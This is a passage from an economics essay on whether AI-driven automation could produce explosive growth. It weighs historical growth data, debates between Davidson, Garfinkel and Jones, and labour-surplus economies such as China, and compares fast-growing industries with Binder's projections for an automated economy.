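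If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would again mean more workers and more ideas. Davidson therefore expects growth to accelerate again if automation is fast enough. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the whole record of world output reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson doesn't take that date literally. He considers stagnation quite plausible too, because slower population growth will eventually mean fewer new researchers.

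The old loop could never run very fast, because people take so long to grow up. In Britain's North American colonies, where land was plentiful, the population still took about 25 years to double. That is a little under 3% a year, which is close to the maximum growth rate of an economy whose workers are human. Factories could turn out robots in weeks, so a loop of the same form could run much faster.

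*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the same history as a sequence of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode had a roughly steady growth rate, about a hundred times that of the mode before. Another increase of that size would shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. The pattern rests on only two transitions, though, and may not hold for a third. Hanson treated the extrapolation as weak evidence.

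### How much the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found almost no evidence that modern growth continued an older acceleration. A one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, and the archaeological data, which he trusts somewhat more, weakly favour it.

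The best-known series also share their sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that for the period before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. Kremer used the same atlas, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

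De Long's early output figures are even less reliable. According to Hanson, De Long estimated output per person before modern records from population growth, using a relation between the two that seems to hold for about 1850 to 1950. Because this method automatically gives low incomes where population grew slowly, his output series can't show whether income and population moved together in ancient times.

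An error in the population estimate for a single year can change the result. If the population in year 1 were 255 million, one and a half times De Long's figure, growth would average 0.042% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.034% over the next fifteen centuries, so the acceleration before 1500 would disappear.

One commenter on the post agreed that the early data are unreliable but did not accept the conclusion. The commenter argued that removing bad data leaves less evidence on both sides and doesn't favour a single break. A history of three separate steady growth rates also needs more assumptions than one noisy, continuous acceleration, so in the commenter's view it should have to fit the data much better to be preferred. The commenter added that growth rose repeatedly in the period with the best data.

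The table above supports that last point, since population growth rose in every period from 1500 to 1900. But a single transition lasting four centuries would produce the same pattern. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) proposes instead that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount changes only at rare breaks. If so, growth rates drift downwards between breaks, and there is no long historical acceleration to extrapolate.

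### Whether a tenfold jump has a precedent

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report (not the Jones of the weak-link model), agrees that growth sped up enormously at least once. His *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* repeats an argument by Lant Pritchett that doesn't depend on ancient data. People below a certain income starve. American income is now about 100 times that minimum, and at 2% a year a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. If growth at that rate had begun much before 1790, earlier Americans would have been too poor to survive.

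He rejects the inference that another tenfold rise in growth, from 3% to 30%, has a precedent, because the ratio depends on a starting rate that nobody knows. If growth used to be 0.3%, it rose tenfold, but if it was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same logic would make 300% growth seem possible. The record firmly supports an increase of about three percentage points.

Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and could do so again, to 3%. The other answers that the record only supports a rise of about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would fit centuries of progress into decades. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only starting rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which excludes rates near zero. He conceded that the objection makes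 him rely less on the ratio.

His example shows that such a jump can happen, but he chose it because the jump happened. A third economist who predicted in 1900 that growth would soon reach 30% would have been wrong for over a century. Ratios and differences are poor guides here because neither shows what changed. The case for much faster growth depends on labour becoming accumulable, and whether that happens matters more than the argument over ancient data. Trammell and Korinek conclude only that growth has accelerated before, so nobody can rule out that it will again.

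Benjamin Jones also finds it hard to imagine what 30% growth would involve. Over 25 years it would make people roughly 700 times richer (he rounds this to 1,000), and he doubts that anyone could invent and install the technologies needed, or overcome resistance from the owners of the old ones. Davidson answered that advanced AI might let everyone consume as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year. This hundredfold increase would take 18 years at 30% growth, and he thinks it wouldn't require much new infrastructure. Jones called that a different argument, about poor countries catching up, which bad government often prevents. But he found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

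His doubt about invention is a weak objection to Binder's calculation, which assumes only more copies of existing machines. The objection about owners and institutions still applies, and so does his version of the weak-link argument. American farming illustrates that argument, since its share of output fell from about half to a couple of per cent as it became more productive.

### Countries with plenty of workers

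Full automation would make labour plentiful, and some countries have industrialised with far more workers than their factories could use. W. Arthur Lewis described such an economy in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954). He divided a poor economy into a small capitalist sector and a large traditional one, mostly farming, where so many people share the work that some could leave with little loss of output. Factories can therefore hire as many workers as they need at a wage slightly above what villagers live on.

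Because the wage doesn't rise, the owners' profits and reinvestment grow with the capital stock. Lewis thought the main puzzle of development was how a country that saved 4% or 5% of its income came to save 12% to 15%. He attributed the increase to profits becoming a larger share of income. The process ends when the villages run out of spare workers and wages start to rise.

Until then, the capitalist sector grows like the AK model, except that it has to pay its workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that it produces 100 a year with 300 of capital, 5% of which wears out each year. It spends 50 on wages and 15 on replacing worn-out capital, and owners reinvest the remaining 35. Capital then grows by about 12% a year. If there were no wages to pay and owners reinvested that 50 too, it would grow by about 28%.

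China came closest to Lewis's conditions on a large scale. In 2000 it had about 490 million rural workers and 230 million urban ones, and in the following decade it invested around 43% of its GDP, more than twice the American share. Even so, its economy grew by about 10% a year rather than 80%.

The table builds up the gap step by step. The first two rows use round numbers for China, assuming that capital is worth two and a half years of output and that 6% of it wears out each year. The other rows use Binder's results for the United States from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, because he has none for China.

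| Economy | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| 43% of output reinvested, as in China | 0.11 |
| All output reinvested | 0.34 |
| All output reinvested, and only in goods that growth requires | 0.61 |
| The same, with plants in emergency operation | 0.85 |
| The same, after paying for robots, poorer deposits and construction lags | 0.59 |

Consumption accounts for the largest part of the gap. If people reinvested everything instead of consuming, the growth rate would roughly triple. Depreciation adds to this effect because replacing worn-out capital takes a smaller share of investment when investment is higher. In China, new capital equals 17% of the existing stock each year, and about a third of it only replaces what wears out. With full reinvestment, replacement would take less than a sixth. This part of the gap is the most certain because calculating it requires only arithmetic.

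It also means that the 10% and 80% figures are not directly comparable. After replacing worn-out capital, China reinvested about a third of its remaining output. An automated economy with a maximum rate of 0.59 that reinvested the same share would grow at about 0.2 a year, only twice as fast as China and about as fast as the solar-powered case in the first table.

The next step, from 0.34 to 0.61, comes partly from leaving out housing, shops, offices and everything else that doesn't help to make machines. Workers who move from a village to a factory town need flats, schools, hospitals and trains, and housing alone took roughly a fifth of China's fixed investment. Robots need shelter at most, so this saving is credible. But the step also assumes that the economy can switch to Binder's mix of industries, which no country has ever had, and it compares round Chinese figures with detailed American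 ones.

The Soviet Union is a partial test, because from 1928 its planners favoured steel and machinery over consumer goods and moved millions of peasants into industry. Steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 17.7 million in 1937, or 17% a year, but most Western estimates put the growth of the whole economy at only 5% or 6%. The planners still left most output to consumption and the military, and forced collectivisation destroyed much of the country's livestock and led to a famine that killed millions of people. The case therefore doesn't refute Binder's calculation, but it shows that an economy can favour machinery and still grow slowly.

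**Longer plant hours** add about 40% to the rate. This figure is uncertain for a comparison with China, because factories with cheap labour often run extra shifts. If Chinese plants ran longer than American ones, the real difference would be smaller.

**Training** costs explain little of the gap, since schools take only a few per cent of output. The time training takes matters more. A farmer can learn a simple assembly job in weeks, but an engineer or toolmaker takes years to train, and a country can't hire large numbers of experienced ones at once. Machines could avoid most of this delay if a skill learned by one could be copied to the others.

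**Imported machinery** works in the opposite direction. Japan, South Korea and China could buy foreign machine tools before they could make them, and copy methods that others had spent decades developing. This should have made them grow faster than an isolated economy with the same investment, although they had to export enough to pay for the imports. An automated world economy would have nobody to import from, which is one reason Binder's first doubling takes longer than the later ones.

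Economists also disagree about how much of these countries' growth came from adding machines. Young estimated that only 1.7 percentage points of South Korea's 10.3% growth came from higher productivity, and the rest from more workers, better education and more capital. Xiaodong Zhu, in *Understanding China's Growth* (2012), attributed more than three-quarters of the growth in Chinese output per person since 1978 to productivity. Part of the difference is in method, because Zhu also credits productivity with the investment that higher productivity makes worthwhile. If his reading is right, China would have grown by less than 10% had it added machines without improving its technology, which leaves a larger gap to explain between past growth of that kind and the rates projected for an automated economy.

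Even China had enough workers only for ordinary growth, a limit the table doesn't show. If urban industry had expanded at 0.59 a year from 2000, it would have absorbed every rural worker within two years, including those who grew the country's food. The urban population actually rose by about 4% a year. The history of labour-rich countries is therefore consistent with a much higher maximum rate but can't confirm it, because no country has had enough workers to test it.

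Binder's maximum rate for the United States was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017, but the economy never grew at close to the maximum rate. While workers are scarce, that rate has almost no influence on actual growth.

### Industries that outgrew their economies

Single industries have expanded at rates close to the projections.

| Industry | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
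| US military aircraft per year, 1939 to 1944 | 2,100 to 96,000 (45 times) | 11 months |
| US spending on data-centre construction, 2021 to 2025 | about 4 times | 2 years |
| World solar power capacity, 2010 to 2024 | 40 to 1,860 gigawatts (46 times) | 2.5 years |
| Chinese steel per year, 2000 to 2010 | 128 to 639 million tonnes (5 times) | 4.3 years |
| Chinese electricity per year, 2000 to 2010 | 1,360 to 4,210 terawatt-hours (3 times) | 6 years |
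| US steel per year, 1939 to 1944 | 53 to 90 million short tons (1.7 times) | 6.5 years |

Aircraft output by weight rose even faster than the number of aircraft, because manufacturers moved from small trainers and fighters to heavy bombers. The solar figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency. The data-centre figure is a rough reading of US Census Bureau estimates in current dollars, so part of the increase is inflation. It also excludes the chips, which cost far more than the buildings. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that computing capacity doubles in about eight months, counting better chips as well as more of them.

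An industry can grow this fast because it takes what it needs from a much larger economy. American aircraft makers had about 60,000 employees in 1939 and around two million at the peak. They hired workers from farms, shops and households, took over car factories and got priority for the country's aluminium. Steel and electricity output rose by only 70% to 80% between 1939 and 1944, and much of the increase came from idle plants.

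Such growth slows as the industry becomes large. Another five doublings at the same output per worker would have required 64 million aircraft workers, about as many as the American workforce and armed forces together. The number of aircraft built rose by only 12% between 1943 and 1944, partly because factories were switching to larger aircraft and the military already had most of what it needed.

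Solar power has benefited in the same way. At Binder's energy payback time of 1.6 years, an industry that grows at 0.27 a year, the average since 2010, uses energy equal to about 43% of its panels' output to make new panels. Coal-fired power stations in China provided much of that energy. An economy that ran only on solar power would have to get it from its own panels, along with the energy for everything else.

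A fast-growing industry hardly affects total growth while it is small. An automated sector that makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 80% a year adds less than one percentage point. The commenter who answered Garfinkel expects AI to raise growth in this way, through an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time the sector reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds five percentage points or more to growth, and it adds ten a year or two later. People looking only at GDP would see little change until shortly before the acceleration. By then the sector would also have to start making its own steel and power, because the rest of the economy would no longer be large enough to supply it.

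Some of Binder's projections exceed this record by more than others. In the simulation from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years in emergency operation. Reaching that number from Forethought's figure of under 100,000 humanoids means doubling about every six months, nearly twice as fast as wartime aircraft production grew. A small industry backed by a large economy might still achieve such growth.

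Electricity is a harder test, because it is already a large industry and everything else depends on it. China took about six years to double its electricity output. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction lag, the first doubling in Binder's simulation takes 4.3 years, only somewhat faster than China. The second takes 2.3 years. No industry of that size has ever doubled that quickly, and the power stations would need turbines, transformers and copper from industries that would also have to double at the same time.
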